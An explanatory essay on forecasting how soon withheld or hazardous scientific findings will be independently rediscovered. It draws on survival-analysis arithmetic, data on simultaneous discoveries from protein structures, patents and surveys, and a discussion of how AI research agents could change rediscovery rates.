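# Forecasting when automated research will rediscover restricted science

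## What does it mean to forecast the rediscovery of a restricted finding?

A restricted finding is a research result that someone keeps from the public because it could do harm. The law may require secrecy, a group of researchers may agree to it, or the finder may decide not to publish. Such findings occur in nuclear physics, cryptography, microbiology and software security. Rediscovery means reaching a result that someone else already has without learning it from them, so a leak or a theft does not count. Forecasting rediscovery means assigning probabilities to how long it will be before someone next discovers the result independently.

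A forecast can start from past cases in which people made the same discovery separately, which the sociologist Robert Merton called multiples. Sociologists, historians and economists have collected such cases, and some have tried to measure how common they are. But AI systems now do research too, and they may reach a withheld result before any person does. It is unclear whether statistics about human scientists can help predict when that might happen.

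### How much time secrecy buys

Suppose a team finds a weakness in a system that many people rely on. The team can publish, which alerts both defenders and attackers, or it can keep quiet while a few trusted people prepare a repair. Keeping quiet helps only until someone hostile finds the same weakness. So the team has to compare the time it takes to put the repair in place with the rediscovery lag, which is the time between a first discovery and the next independent one.

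Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a decision of this kind. In late 2023, researchers at the company began a confidential project on a weakness in biosecurity screening. They spent ten months working with outside partners on test methods and fixes, then published in October 2025, once the fixes were in wide use. Waiting that long makes sense only if rediscovery within two years is unlikely, or if publishing early would be worse than rediscovery.

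The value of a delay depends on what defence is possible. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether an effective solution exists, how many people will work on it, and how hard it is to spread once found. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks and send the patch out automatically. But a flaw in the master-key systems of apartment buildings and hotels, which a researcher described in 2003, had no simple and complete remedy short of replacing the systems. Where no defence is possible, the only benefit of secrecy is the delay itself.

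Secrecy can also slow the defence down. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes how scientists reported a new subtype of botulinum toxin in 2013 but left its genetic sequence out of public databases because they believed no existing antitoxin worked against it. This also limited how many groups could work on a countermeasure. When other laboratories eventually examined the organism, their results contradicted the original claims about how different the toxin was and whether existing antitoxins worked. Withholding the sequence had protected the public from a danger that the discoverers had probably overestimated, and had delayed the discovery of their mistake.

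A forecast of quick rediscovery can also be misused to justify publishing. Researchers sometimes argue that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument from the decision, because if everyone reasons that way, everyone publishes. They would rather have each researcher ask what choice the whole field should make. This seems right as a rule about when to publish, but it doesn't help with planning a defence. A rival's paper gives attackers the result whether or not the rival should have written it, so the holder of a restricted finding still needs to forecast when that paper will appear.

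### Hazardous knowledge and the ability to use it

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The risk can lie in specific data, such as a weapon's blueprint, or in a general idea, if a well-prepared reader can work out the details alone. It can also come from drawing attention to one potent possibility among many that are already public, because an adversary would otherwise have to search through them. Restricted findings are a narrower class than information hazards, because plenty of hazardous information is available in open libraries.

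Bostrom observes that showing something can be done, as the first nuclear bomb did, makes others more likely to try it and succeed. He also notes that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable and search harder. The speed of rediscovery therefore depends on what outsiders know, including whether they know that there is a secret.

Knowing a result is also different from being able to use it. Lewis and colleagues point out that only something like a state could make practical use of even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in banking software. Biological results fall in between. Using them takes varying amounts of money, time, equipment, and tacit knowledge, which laboratory workers pick up by practice and seldom write down. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude from this gap that a publication most helps actors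 in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the result but not to discover it.

The date of rediscovery is not the date of harm, and the same forecast can support opposite decisions. Lewis and colleagues argue that defenders may as well share an easily rediscovered result widely if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because those attackers either have it or soon will. Publishing the same result is risky when the likely attackers are many and unskilled, because many of them would never have found it alone. A forecaster therefore has to say who is expected to rediscover a finding, as well as when.

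### Withheld, unfound and redacted results

A restricted finding can be in one of three situations, which call for different forecasts but are often confused by people who worry about "dangerous research". A finding is withheld if a few people know it and keep it to themselves, unfound if nobody has it yet but many could look for it, and redacted if it is public with key details removed. Institutions already make choices that lead to each situation. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out a review procedure for a biosecurity centre at the research organisation RAND. Depending on the risk, it recommends sharing results only with people who need to know them, not doing the research at all, or publishing without the methods or the sensitive data. The procedure scores likelihood from one to five, and a rediscovery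 forecast would add the date that such a score lacks.

Data on human rediscovery apply most directly to withheld results, because the first discovery gives a date to count from and shows that at least one team could reach the result. The match is still imperfect, since most of the data come from open science, where publication ends the search. Clancy notes in *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of the research, that the people best able to make a discovery independently are also likely to hear of it once it is published and then stop trying. Their discoveries never happen and so can't be counted, a problem statisticians call censoring. When a result is withheld, other searchers keep working, but ordinary publication records do not show this period of continued search.

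Strictly, a result that nobody has found yet cannot be rediscovered. The standard example is mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural ones. In December 2024 a large group of scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, at least a decade before anyone could do it, as some of the group later recalled in Think Global Health. They estimated that such organisms might be possible in 10 to 30 years. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), published by RAND almost two years later, gives the same range, counted from the later date. These estimates are expert judgements about how hard a set of technical problems will prove, and a count of past double discoveries would do little to improve them. Such a count might help estimate how long the first team to succeed would remain the only one.

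Someone searching for a redacted result already has the question, knows that an answer exists, and usually has most of the method. This makes the work closer to replication, which means reproducing a result from a paper that states it. In 2019 OpenAI announced a text-generating model called GPT-2 but at first withheld the trained weights (the numbers that make the model work) of the larger versions. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and released their version, partly to show that withholding the weights was futile. People who must find both the question and the answer will usually need longer. For redacted results, human rediscovery rates are therefore at best a floor, and the true rate is probably higher.

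The boundaries between these categories are blurry. A withheld result becomes more like a redacted one once its holders announce that they have it, because outsiders then know roughly where to look. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet but withheld the details. Using data on secrets that nobody suspected would overestimate the time to rediscovery in such a case.

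### The arithmetic of waiting

These forecasts use the mathematics of the study of lifetimes. The basic quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that somebody rediscovers a finding that nobody has rediscovered yet. ("Hazard" is a statistical term here and does not refer to how dangerous the finding is.) A hazard rate of 5% a year applies only to findings that nobody has rediscovered by the start of that year.

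Take that 5% as an illustration. After one year the chance that the finding is still unique is 95%. To remain unique for a second year it has to escape again, so the chance falls to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. After ten years it is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60,

or about 60%. This figure is the survival probability. With a constant yearly chance *p*, the survival probability after *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*. The median wait is the time at which it drops to one half, and for *p* = 0.05 that is

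ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5 years.

Of a large number of findings with this rate, half would be rediscovered within 13.5 years. The average wait is longer, about 20 years, because some findings would not be rediscovered for a very long time.

The median can mislead a holder who fears a disaster, because that holder's decision depends on the early part of the curve. At 5% a year, the median is 13.5 years, but the chance of rediscovery reaches about one in ten within two years, roughly the length of the Microsoft project. A defence that takes three years to build would come too late about 14% of the time. Whether that risk is tolerable depends on how much harm rediscovery would do.

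A constant rate also means that a finding still unique after ten years has the same 5% chance of being rediscovered in the eleventh. Clancy, who uses the same sort of calculation, points out that it assumes an unchanging rate and treats all ideas alike. Real findings are unlikely to fit these assumptions. Neighbouring discoveries may make a missed result easier to see over time, or the field may move on and leave it behind. Important ideas also draw more searchers. No holder knows the true rate, but ten years without a sign of rediscovery are some evidence that it was low, provided that a rediscoverer would have given a sign. This is a serious caveat for restricted findings, because the second discoverer may keep quiet as well.

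### From scientists to research agents

A research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out research steps such as reading, coding and running experiments. One early example is The AI Scientist, which researchers at the company Sakana AI, the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia developed for machine learning research. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how the system used language models to propose an idea and write code to test it, then ran the experiments, plotted the results and wrote a paper with a literature review. An automated reviewer then assessed the paper. The system generated hundreds of papers in a week. A human researcher later independently pursued and published one of its more creative ideas, so human and machine research have overlapped at least once, although sharing an idea for a study is much less than reaching the same finding.

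The amount of research agents do is a poor guide to their ability to answer research questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents in two case studies, using questions from human research projects. The agents reviewed the literature well and ran real experiments using hundreds of hours of computing time. Their initial hypotheses resembled the human researchers' first approaches, but they settled on unpromising ones too quickly and did not substantively answer the questions. If agents tend to start where people do, the record of human research may help us guess which results they will look for, though two cases cannot establish this.

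What an agent receives at the start also matters. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports tests, called rediscovery tasks, in which agents get the research question and experimental setup of an existing paper but not its findings. In the terms used above, these tasks resemble a redacted result more than a withheld one, because somebody has already chosen the right question.

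The main difficulty is using data about people to forecast what machines will do, when the machines' number, cost and ability change within months. A human rediscovery rate reflects how many people are looking and how often they succeed. Training a specialist takes years, so the number of specialists changes slowly and a rate from one decade helps predict the next. The operator of a research agent, given the money, can start a thousand copies in an afternoon. Those copies may achieve far less than a thousand scientists would, because copies of one model are prone to the same mistakes. But a new model may be able to make a finding that no number of copies of the old one could have made, and then the hazard rate jumps from near zero to a high level on the day of release. New instruments have caused similar jumps in human science, but not several times a year.

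Even smooth growth in the yearly chance of rediscovery would change the earlier result. Suppose the chance starts at 5% and doubles each year, to 10%, 20% and 40%. The probability that the finding has not been rediscovered after four years is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.60, or about 41%, so the median wait falls in the fourth year rather than the fourteenth. The doubling is invented, but if the real chance grew similarly, a forecaster who used the human rate unchanged would make an error of about this size.

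Research agents may also change who rediscovers a restricted finding. Withholding a result works best against people who could use it but could not find it themselves. A group with money and a laboratory but no first-rate scientists is in that position today, and a capable enough agent would supply the expertise it lacks. The record of human rediscoveries contains little evidence about such groups, because it consists largely of scientists and inventors who published or applied for patents, and it omits groups that were never able to make the discovery.

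## How often do researchers independently make the same discovery?

Newton and Leibniz independently developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace independently arrived at natural selection. To measure how common such multiples are, researchers must also count singletons, the discoveries that only one person or team is known to have made. A handful of studies come close to counting both. Their results range from about one discovery in 5,000 to about one in twelve, mostly because the researchers chose to count different things.

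### Surveys of scientists

In spring 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 American academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and he reported the results in *Competition in Science* (1974). According to Clancy, 63% said that another scientist had beaten them to publication (now called being "scooped") at least once, and 16% said it had happened more than once.

These figures cover whole careers, which give researchers many chances to be beaten to a discovery. Another of Hagstrom's questions is more useful for forecasting because it asked how worried people were about being beaten on their current research. 1.2% answered that it had already happened. Clancy assumes that the average respondent was halfway through a project, and so doubles the figure to get a risk of about 2.5% per project.

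This may be too low. A scientist who lost a race and dropped the project would no longer have called it current. The career figure points the same way, because at 2.5% a project it takes about 39 projects to have a 63% chance of at least one scoop:

1 − 0.975^39 ≈ 0.63.

That is a lot of projects for a sample that included young scientists. Either the risk per project was higher than 2.5%, or some respondents counted rival papers that only partly overlapped with their own.

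The rate also depends on how much scientists tell one another about their work. If two teams talk early, one can change course before both make the same discovery. *For Money or Glory?* (Hong and Walsh, 2008) compared surveys of experimental biologists, mathematicians and physicists made about 30 years apart and found that secrecy had grown. By 1998, only 13% of the experimental biologists felt safe discussing their current work with everyone doing similar research. Fear of being scooped was the factor most closely related to this secrecy. A rate from 1966 may therefore understate how often researchers duplicate each other's work in a competitive modern field.

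### Races in structural biology

The best data come from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. There is one right answer to what shape a protein has, and 91% of solved structures come from the same method, passing X-rays through a crystal, so it is fairly easy to tell when two teams have made the same discovery. Journals require teams to deposit each solved structure in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it hidden until publication, usually two to six months later. A second team that deposits the structure during those months cannot have copied it from the archive.

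*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used these dates to find races, in which two or more teams had deposited the same or a very similar protein before any of them released it. There were 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or just under 5%. In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine, but the Irvine team deposited its structure a week earlier and published in *Science*. The Leiden team learned of this while its own paper was under review, and noted that the two groups had found essentially the same arrangement.

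Clancy, working from an earlier version of the study, reports that 2.9% of proteins had more than one discoverer. In the published paper, 2.9% is the share of projects that lost a race. Most deposits in the archive follow up on a structure that is already public, so nobody can race to be first with them. This means that neither the 2.9% nor the 5% quite measures how often a new finding has an independent second discoverer close behind. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) keeps only the first structure of each protein, which leaves 20,434, and about 7% of these were in a race. This is probably the best available estimate.

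The 7% includes only rivals who had already finished. Hill and Stein also looked for teams that had collected their X-ray data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's structure came out. Among projects with the necessary dates, they found 1,778 of these scoops, compared with 979 in which the losing team had already deposited. If the same ratio held for first structures, about 20% of them would have had an independent team that had at least collected its data.

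The 20% figure is rough because the two samples differ. The unfinished teams did eventually deposit their structures, but by then they had seen the winner's, and they were more likely than other losers to use a known structure as a template for their own. Some might have failed without that help. On the other hand, teams that gave up after losing do not appear in the archive. The unfinished teams released their structures an average of 2.1 years after the winner, partly because they did more work to make up for coming second.

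All these figures depend on what counts as the same discovery. Hill and Stein group proteins whose sequences are at least 50% similar, which could overcount multiples. However, the appendix to *Scooped!* shows that the titles of rival papers at this level resemble each other as much as those of rival papers on identical proteins. Hill and Stein also undercount multiples by leaving out some of the clearest ones, namely structures released less than two weeks apart and pairs that a journal published together in one issue.

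Hill and Stein also tested whether scientists know how likely they are to be scooped. They asked structural biologists to imagine they had just completed a very promising project and to estimate the chance that they would be scooped before publication. The average answer was 27%. The actual rate was 2.9% overall, and 8.1% in a subsample chosen to resemble the imagined project. Hill and Stein point out that the respondents may have counted looser kinds of overlap as scoops. But if the discoverers of a restricted finding are asked how soon someone else will reach it, they may similarly predict that it will happen sooner than it does.

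### Words and citations

Few other fields have an archive like this, so researchers have looked for signs of multiples in the text of papers. Clancy describes a study of evolutionary medicine by Painter and colleagues (2020), who listed the technical words used in the field's papers from 1991 to 2006, then looked for new ones that appeared from 2007 onwards and stayed in use. Of 3,488 such words, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks the true rate of independent discovery was nearer 2% or 3%, because the count includes cases where one author used the new word in two papers. The remaining words may not all represent independent discoveries. Most of the ideas came from other fields, and bringing a known concept into a new field is usually easier than discovering it. Two authors might also have heard it at the same conference.

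Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, used citations to find cases where researchers made the same discovery independently. If later authors repeatedly cite the same two papers in one bracket, they are probably crediting both with one idea. Bikard writes on INSEAD Knowledge, his business school's website, that this method produced a public dataset of 10,927 pairs. Clancy notes that the paired papers are similar in wording and close in date, and that journals often printed them back to back.

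Dividing the 10,927 pairs by the 29.3 million papers in PubMed, the medical database he searched, gives a rate of about 0.04%, which is too low because most of those papers could never have entered the dataset. Each paper in a pair needed at least five citations, and at least three papers citing both had to be available in full text. Nobody knows how many papers qualify. The rate would be about 0.4 pairs per hundred eligible papers if one in ten qualified, and 3.7 if one in a hundred did. The method also misses multiples in which one paper received nearly all the credit, or in which the losing team never published.

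Two recent studies search for multiples on a much larger scale. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) argue from citation records that breakthroughs usually come in multiples. They selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a high disruption index, a score that rises when later authors cite a paper without citing the older work behind it. Papers count as multiples of each other if they displaced the same older work in later citations. Turing and Church are a multiple because both displaced Gödel, and so are the 1953 papers on DNA by Watson and Crick and by Franklin and Gosling. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray data, so their discovery was not independent in the sense a forecaster needs. The study also starts from successful papers, so it gives no rate for discoveries in general. Its more useful result is that a few breakthroughs have far more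 co-discoverers than they would if every discovery had the same chance of being repeated.

In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2026) found that the disruption index can give conflicting scores to two papers that report the same discovery, which is a problem for anyone using it to find multiples. Their alternative uses a neural network to compare the later research that papers lead to, and identifies the papers with the most similar later research as twins. Researchers could eventually use such a tool to estimate how often multiples occur across science, if someone checked a random sample of the twins by hand.

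### Why patents give such different answers

Until 2013 the United States granted a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first. When two parties applied for substantially the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. Clancy compares 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014, compiled by Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020), with about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same years. The number of decisions was 0.02% of the number of successful applications, or about one for every 4,700.

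Patent examiners also reject applications because an earlier patent already covers the idea, and Clancy uses these rejections for a second estimate. Cotropia and Schwartz (2018) studied 1.4 million patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Examiners used about 14% of them as grounds for rejecting an application filed between 2008 and 2017. Many of these rejections concerned a single claim, which the applicant could narrow or drop. To estimate how many prevented a patent, Clancy uses figures from Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in which 56% of applications were rejected for lack of novelty at some point and 32% never became patents. Even if lack of novelty caused every failure, only 57% (32/56) of the applications rejected for it would have failed. Applying that share to the 14% suggests that at most about 8% of patented inventions were reinvented over a decade.

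Clancy does not put much weight on this number. It is an upper limit only for repeat inventions that failed at the patent office. It leaves out inventors who found the earlier patent in a search and gave up, and it includes people who knew of the invention and tried to patent a variation.

The studies allow very different lengths of time for a second discoverer to appear:

| Evidence | What counts as a repeat | Time allowed | Share repeated |
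|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, 1966 | A scientist reports that a rival published first | One project | About 2.5% of projects |
| First structures of proteins, to 2018 | Another team deposits a similar protein | Usually 2 to 6 months | About 7% |
| New technical words, 2007–2011 | Another paper introduces the same word | The same year | At most 5.6% |
| Patent interferences, 1998–2014 | Two parties claim the same invention | Around the time of application | 0.02% |
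| Novelty rejections, 2008–2017 | An earlier patent blocks a later application | About 10 years | At most 8% |

The two patent figures come from the same office but differ by a factor of 400, so the gap between patents and papers is weak evidence that inventors duplicate each other less than scientists do. An interference was a legal contest that required both parties to apply and to claim substantially the same thing. An inventor who heard about a rival and did not apply left no record. The 6.3 million patents also include many small variations that nobody else had a reason to attempt, whereas structural biologists choose from a common stock of known proteins.

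Engineering problems also tend to have more than one solution. Two companies can solve the same problem in different ways and both receive patents, and neither the interference count nor the novelty rejections will include the case. Someone guarding a restricted finding should count it as a repeat, because a second method of achieving the same result is as dangerous as the first. The interference figure is therefore much too low for this purpose.

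Patents provide some evidence on how many people stop searching once a result is public. In 2000 the United States began publishing most patent applications 18 months after filing, instead of keeping them secret until the patent was granted. Clancy reports that Lück and colleagues (2020) found that earlier publication reduced the number of later applications that clashed with pending ones by 5% to 15%. Most of the overlap remained, so publication may discourage fewer people than one would expect. However, the change only shortened a temporary period of secrecy, and the effect could be quite different for a finding kept secret for decades.

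### Important discoveries have more rivals

Researchers independently make the same discovery much more often when the result is sought-after than when it is obscure, and an average over all discoveries hides this difference. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein measured how promising each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. They did this by predicting how often other scientists would cite the eventual paper, using only facts available in advance, such as the protein's organism and how many papers had already discussed it. The most promising proteins were in races more than 10% of the time, and the least promising less than 6%. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of promise raised the chance of a race by 3.8 percentage points, an increase of over 60%.

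The difference between a famous problem and a forgotten one is probably much larger, because this comparison is between papers expected to be only somewhat above and somewhat below the middle in citations. Proteins at the 90th percentile of promise were expected to reach the 63rd percentile of citations, and those at the 10th were expected to reach the 31st. The predictions explained only about 18% of the variation in the papers' citation ranks. Clancy reports a more extreme contrast from an earlier version of the study, in which the most popular group of similar proteins attracted almost 50 times as many deposits as the median group.

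Competition also led teams to finish the more promising structures about two and a half months sooner and do lower-quality work. Hill and Stein then ran an experiment with researchers from several sciences, randomly varying how promising a hypothetical project sounded. The researchers expected more rivals on the more promising projects, so the pattern is unlikely to be limited to proteins.

Papers on structures that were in a race also received more actual citations, averaging 26 over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Hagstrom similarly found that frequently cited scientists were more likely to have lost a race, and according to Clancy, this held after Hagstrom adjusted for how many papers they had published.

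Cotropia and Schwartz found that examiners more often used valuable patents to reject later applications. They judged a patent's value by how often other patents cited it, whether its owner kept paying renewal fees, and whether it ended up in court. This evidence is weaker, since examiners are more likely to know about famous patents and may miss repeats of obscure ones.

### Do hazardous findings attract a crowd?

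Scientists choose projects by how promising they look beforehand. Clancy concludes that the discoveries least likely to have a second discoverer are those that turn out to be important but did not look it in advance. Hazardous findings can be of this kind. A laboratory may notice something dangerous while studying an organism for another reason, and nobody else may have had cause to run that experiment. The rates for important discoveries may therefore be too high for such findings, even though anyone who withholds a result believes that it matters.

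Other hazardous findings answer questions that many people are already asking, such as whether a widely used cipher can be broken. That question is precise, specialists know it matters, and anyone who breaks the cipher will know they have succeeded. In these respects the problem resembles determining the structure of a promising protein, except that there may be several ways to break a cipher, which makes it more likely that someone else will find one.

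Restricted research offers different rewards, though, and none of these studies measures the effect of that difference. The scientists in the Protein Data Bank wanted citations and the inventors wanted patents. An academic who cannot publish a finding gets neither, so fewer academics may look for it, while a government or a criminal group may want it more. Social pressure also affects how many people compete. For example, scientists' warning against mirror bacteria may leave that field with fewer open competitors than its importance would suggest, though nobody can count those working in secret.

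The holder of a restricted finding should ask how many groups were working on the question before the discovery, and how important the answer looked to them. If the question was well known and well defined, a sensible starting estimate is a 10% or greater chance, as for the most promising proteins, that a rival has already finished or will within months. If the discovery was an accident, 2% or 3% may be too high.

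## What do lists of multiple discoveries prove?

Scholars listed multiple discoveries long before anyone tried to measure how common they are. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed* reports that they thought further research could lengthen the list considerably.

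Some of the best-known cases are very close races. (Roughly) Daily (2025) recounts that Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented incandescent light bulbs in 1880.

Enough cases like these refute the idea that every great discovery needs one particular genius. But we can't use them to estimate how common multiple discoveries are because, as Clancy points out, the compilers did not survey a full population of ideas. For the same reason, we couldn't work out what share of births produce twins from a list of 148 pairs of twins.

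### Merton's claim about singletons

Merton drew a much stronger conclusion. In 1961 he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), including those that appear to be singletons. On this view, singletons need a special explanation, and Merton's was that somebody else would have made the discovery if the first person's announcement had not stopped them. As evidence he pointed to how much scientists care about being first, since people without rivals would have little reason to hurry. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments.

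Merton's claim is hard to test because, whenever a discovery has only one known discoverer, a defender can suppose that a rival heard the news and gave up. Such rivals do exist, but a defender can just as easily suppose one where there was none. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) quotes Merton himself calling his hypothesis "apparently incorrigible".

The bigger problem for a forecaster is that "in principle" gives no date. Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts* reports that in most of the cases on Ogburn and Thomas's list, the discoveries occurred within the same decade. That is weak evidence that rediscovery is usually quick, since people who look for near-simultaneous inventions will mostly find short gaps.

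Some mathematical results were rediscovered more than a century later. In 1619 Kepler classified the semiregular tilings, a family of repeating patterns made from regular polygons. According to Whitty, others rediscovered the classification in 1887, 1905 and 1907. In 1979 Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about groups of permutations, and a colleague later noticed that most of it was in a book Camille Jordan had published in 1870. The same theorem could therefore enter a list with a gap of less than a year or of 109 years, depending on which pair of discoverers the compiler knew about. One suggested reason for the neglect is that the theorem had little use until mathematicians were completing a much larger classification. If so, the date of rediscovery depended more on when people wanted the result than on how hard it was to find.

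Merton was more careful about inevitability than his famous sentence suggests. He and his colleague Elinor Barber studied 264 multiples closely, and in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) warned that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody had properly identified. Historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed. Merton said nobody knew how many scientists, and how able, must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. The holder of a restricted finding needs to know this. Merton also argued that if a funding agency cut the number of grants on a problem to one or a few, the discovery might stop being inevitable for that period.

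### Price's model of missed discoveries

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price tried to estimate what the lists leave out. He compared possible discoveries to apples on a tree and scientists to blindfolded pickers. Suppose 1,000 pickers each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, regardless of what the others do.

Any one picker misses a particular apple with probability 999/1,000. The chance that all 1,000 pickers miss it is

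(999/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37.

So about 37% of the apples stay on the tree. The rest follows from the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for how often an event happens when there are many chances for it and each is small. If *m* is the average number of discoverers per possible discovery, the probability that exactly *k* people make it is

P(*k*) = *m*^*k* e^(−*m*) / *k*!

With *m* = 1, this gives 37% for no discoverers, 37% for one, and 26% for two or more. Only the 63% with at least one discoverer are visible, and 26/63 of those, or about 42%, are multiples.

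Merton's 1961 paper broke down his 264 multiples by the number of discoverers, which allows a comparison:

| Number of discoverers | Price's model, per 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton's multiples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
| 1 | 368 | Unknown |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | Fewer than 1 | 11 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks. The model's multiples also add up to 264, but only because it has 1,000 apples, and nobody knows how many discoveries were possible. The proportions between the rows do test the model, and they are about right for two, three and four discoverers but badly wrong for six or more. A different average does not help. An average of 1.4 would match the typical number of discoverers per multiple on Merton's list but predict only about 156 doublets and two cases with six or more discoverers.

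Merton had no data for the first two rows, which a forecaster needs most. The estimate that 37% of possible discoveries go unmade is extrapolated from cases in which at least two people made the same discovery.

Even if Price's model were right, its 42% figure would suit only a holder of a secret who is certain to be first, because it is the share of discoveries that have more than one discoverer. A holder who does not know whether someone else already has the result is like a randomly chosen discoverer, and 63% of discoverers in the model share their discovery with someone else. The second figure is higher because a discovery with five discoverers counts once among the discoveries but five times among the discoverers.

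Studies that start from a whole population give a very different average. In Price's model the share of discoveries that are multiples is

1 − *m* / (e^*m* − 1),

which is close to *m*/2 when *m* is small. Clancy's figure of 2.9% for proteins therefore implies an average of about 0.06 discoverers per possible discovery. The 7% for proteins whose structure nobody had published before implies about 0.14. At 0.06, scientists would miss 94% of possible discoveries, and singletons would outnumber doublets by more than thirty to one.

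An average of 1 is about 17 times 0.06. Part of this gap arises because the protein figures count only rivals who finished within months of each other, while a historian's list can include rediscoveries decades later. But the lists also contain an unusual selection of discoveries, and the dispute over Price's model helps show how much that could matter.

### Chance, communication and unequal appeal

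Lists of multiple discoveries became the standard evidence that discoveries are inevitable. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued in 1978 that they pointed to chance instead, because the number of discoverers per discovery follows a Poisson distribution. One would expect this distribution if many people try and each has a small probability of success. Some discoveries then get two or three discoverers by luck, and others get none.

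The numbers support him on one point. If discoveries were close to inevitable, scientists would miss very few of them, so the average number of discoverers would have to be high. With an average of 5, less than 1% of discoveries would go unmade, but most would have several discoverers, and quadruplets would be about twice as common as doublets. Merton's list has more than ten doublets for every quadruplet. A defender of inevitability could reply that a historian who has found two discoverers has little reason to look for more. This is probably true of obscure cases, but it can hardly explain the whole difference.

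Simonton's later work showed how little a good fit can establish. In 1986 he ran six computer simulations based on the same chance process. In some, he also assumed that a discovery became unavailable once someone had made it, that scientists told each other about their successes and failures, or that some attempts were more likely to succeed than others. All six produced the same distribution of doublets, triplets and so on, but they differed in how many possible discoveries nobody made. A forecaster therefore cannot infer from the distribution of multiples alone how often a findable result goes unfound.

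In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner tested the Poisson distribution against rivals, and their criticism of it centred on communication. They favoured a distribution in which each discovery makes another one less likely, as would happen if scientists heard about a result and stopped looking for it. This describes open science more realistically than Price's blindfolded pickers, but it would not apply to a result that its finder withholds.

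If one discovery discourages the next, discoveries with very many discoverers should be especially rare. Li and colleagues found the reverse in four datasets: Merton's 264 cases, 1,434 that Simonton had gathered over a decade, 880 from the Protein Data Bank, and 624 breakthroughs identified from citation records with the help of a language model. Compared with the Poisson distribution, all four had a long tail, meaning far more cases with many co-discoverers. The first two datasets might have long tails because historians search harder for rivals of famous discoverers. The protein data are more convincing, because scientists deposit structures in the archive whether or not anyone finds the race interesting.

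The most natural explanation for a long tail is that some possible discoveries attract far more researchers than others. In Price's apple model, all discoveries are equally easy to reach. Communication may still reduce how often each discovery is repeated, but differences in appeal appear to matter more.

An invented example shows how these differences could produce the gap between lists and whole-population studies. Suppose nine in ten possible discoveries are obscure and average 0.1 discoverers each, while the rest are sought-after and average 4. Among the discoveries people actually make, 5% of the obscure ones and 93% of the sought-after ones are multiples. The combined rate is 52%, far from the rate in either group.

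If a historian in this imaginary world compiled a complete list of multiples, about 96% of the entries would come from the sought-after tenth. Anyone who fitted a Poisson distribution to the list would conclude that the average possible discovery has about four discoverers, eight times the true average of about 0.5, even if every entry were accurate.

### Does a shared ancestor make two papers the same discovery?

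Li and colleagues' citation method depends on an inference that needs checking. They reason that if two new papers displaced the same older one because each solved its problem better, the new papers must have solved the same problem.

Their main evidence concerns scientific fields. A database gave each paper an average of two labels from a list of 292 fields, such as molecular biology or discrete mathematics. Among the papers with the highest disruption scores, 62% shared a label with the older paper they displaced, compared with 1.5% expected by chance. This is good evidence that papers usually displace work in their own field. But it compares a new paper with an older one it cites, while the claim that matters is about two new papers that cite the same older one.

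Suppose two new papers have the same ancestor, and each has an independent 62% chance of sharing a field with it. Both will share a field with it only 38% of the time (0.62 × 0.62), and even then each might match a different one of its field labels. Two papers in the same field, such as molecular biology, can also report different discoveries.

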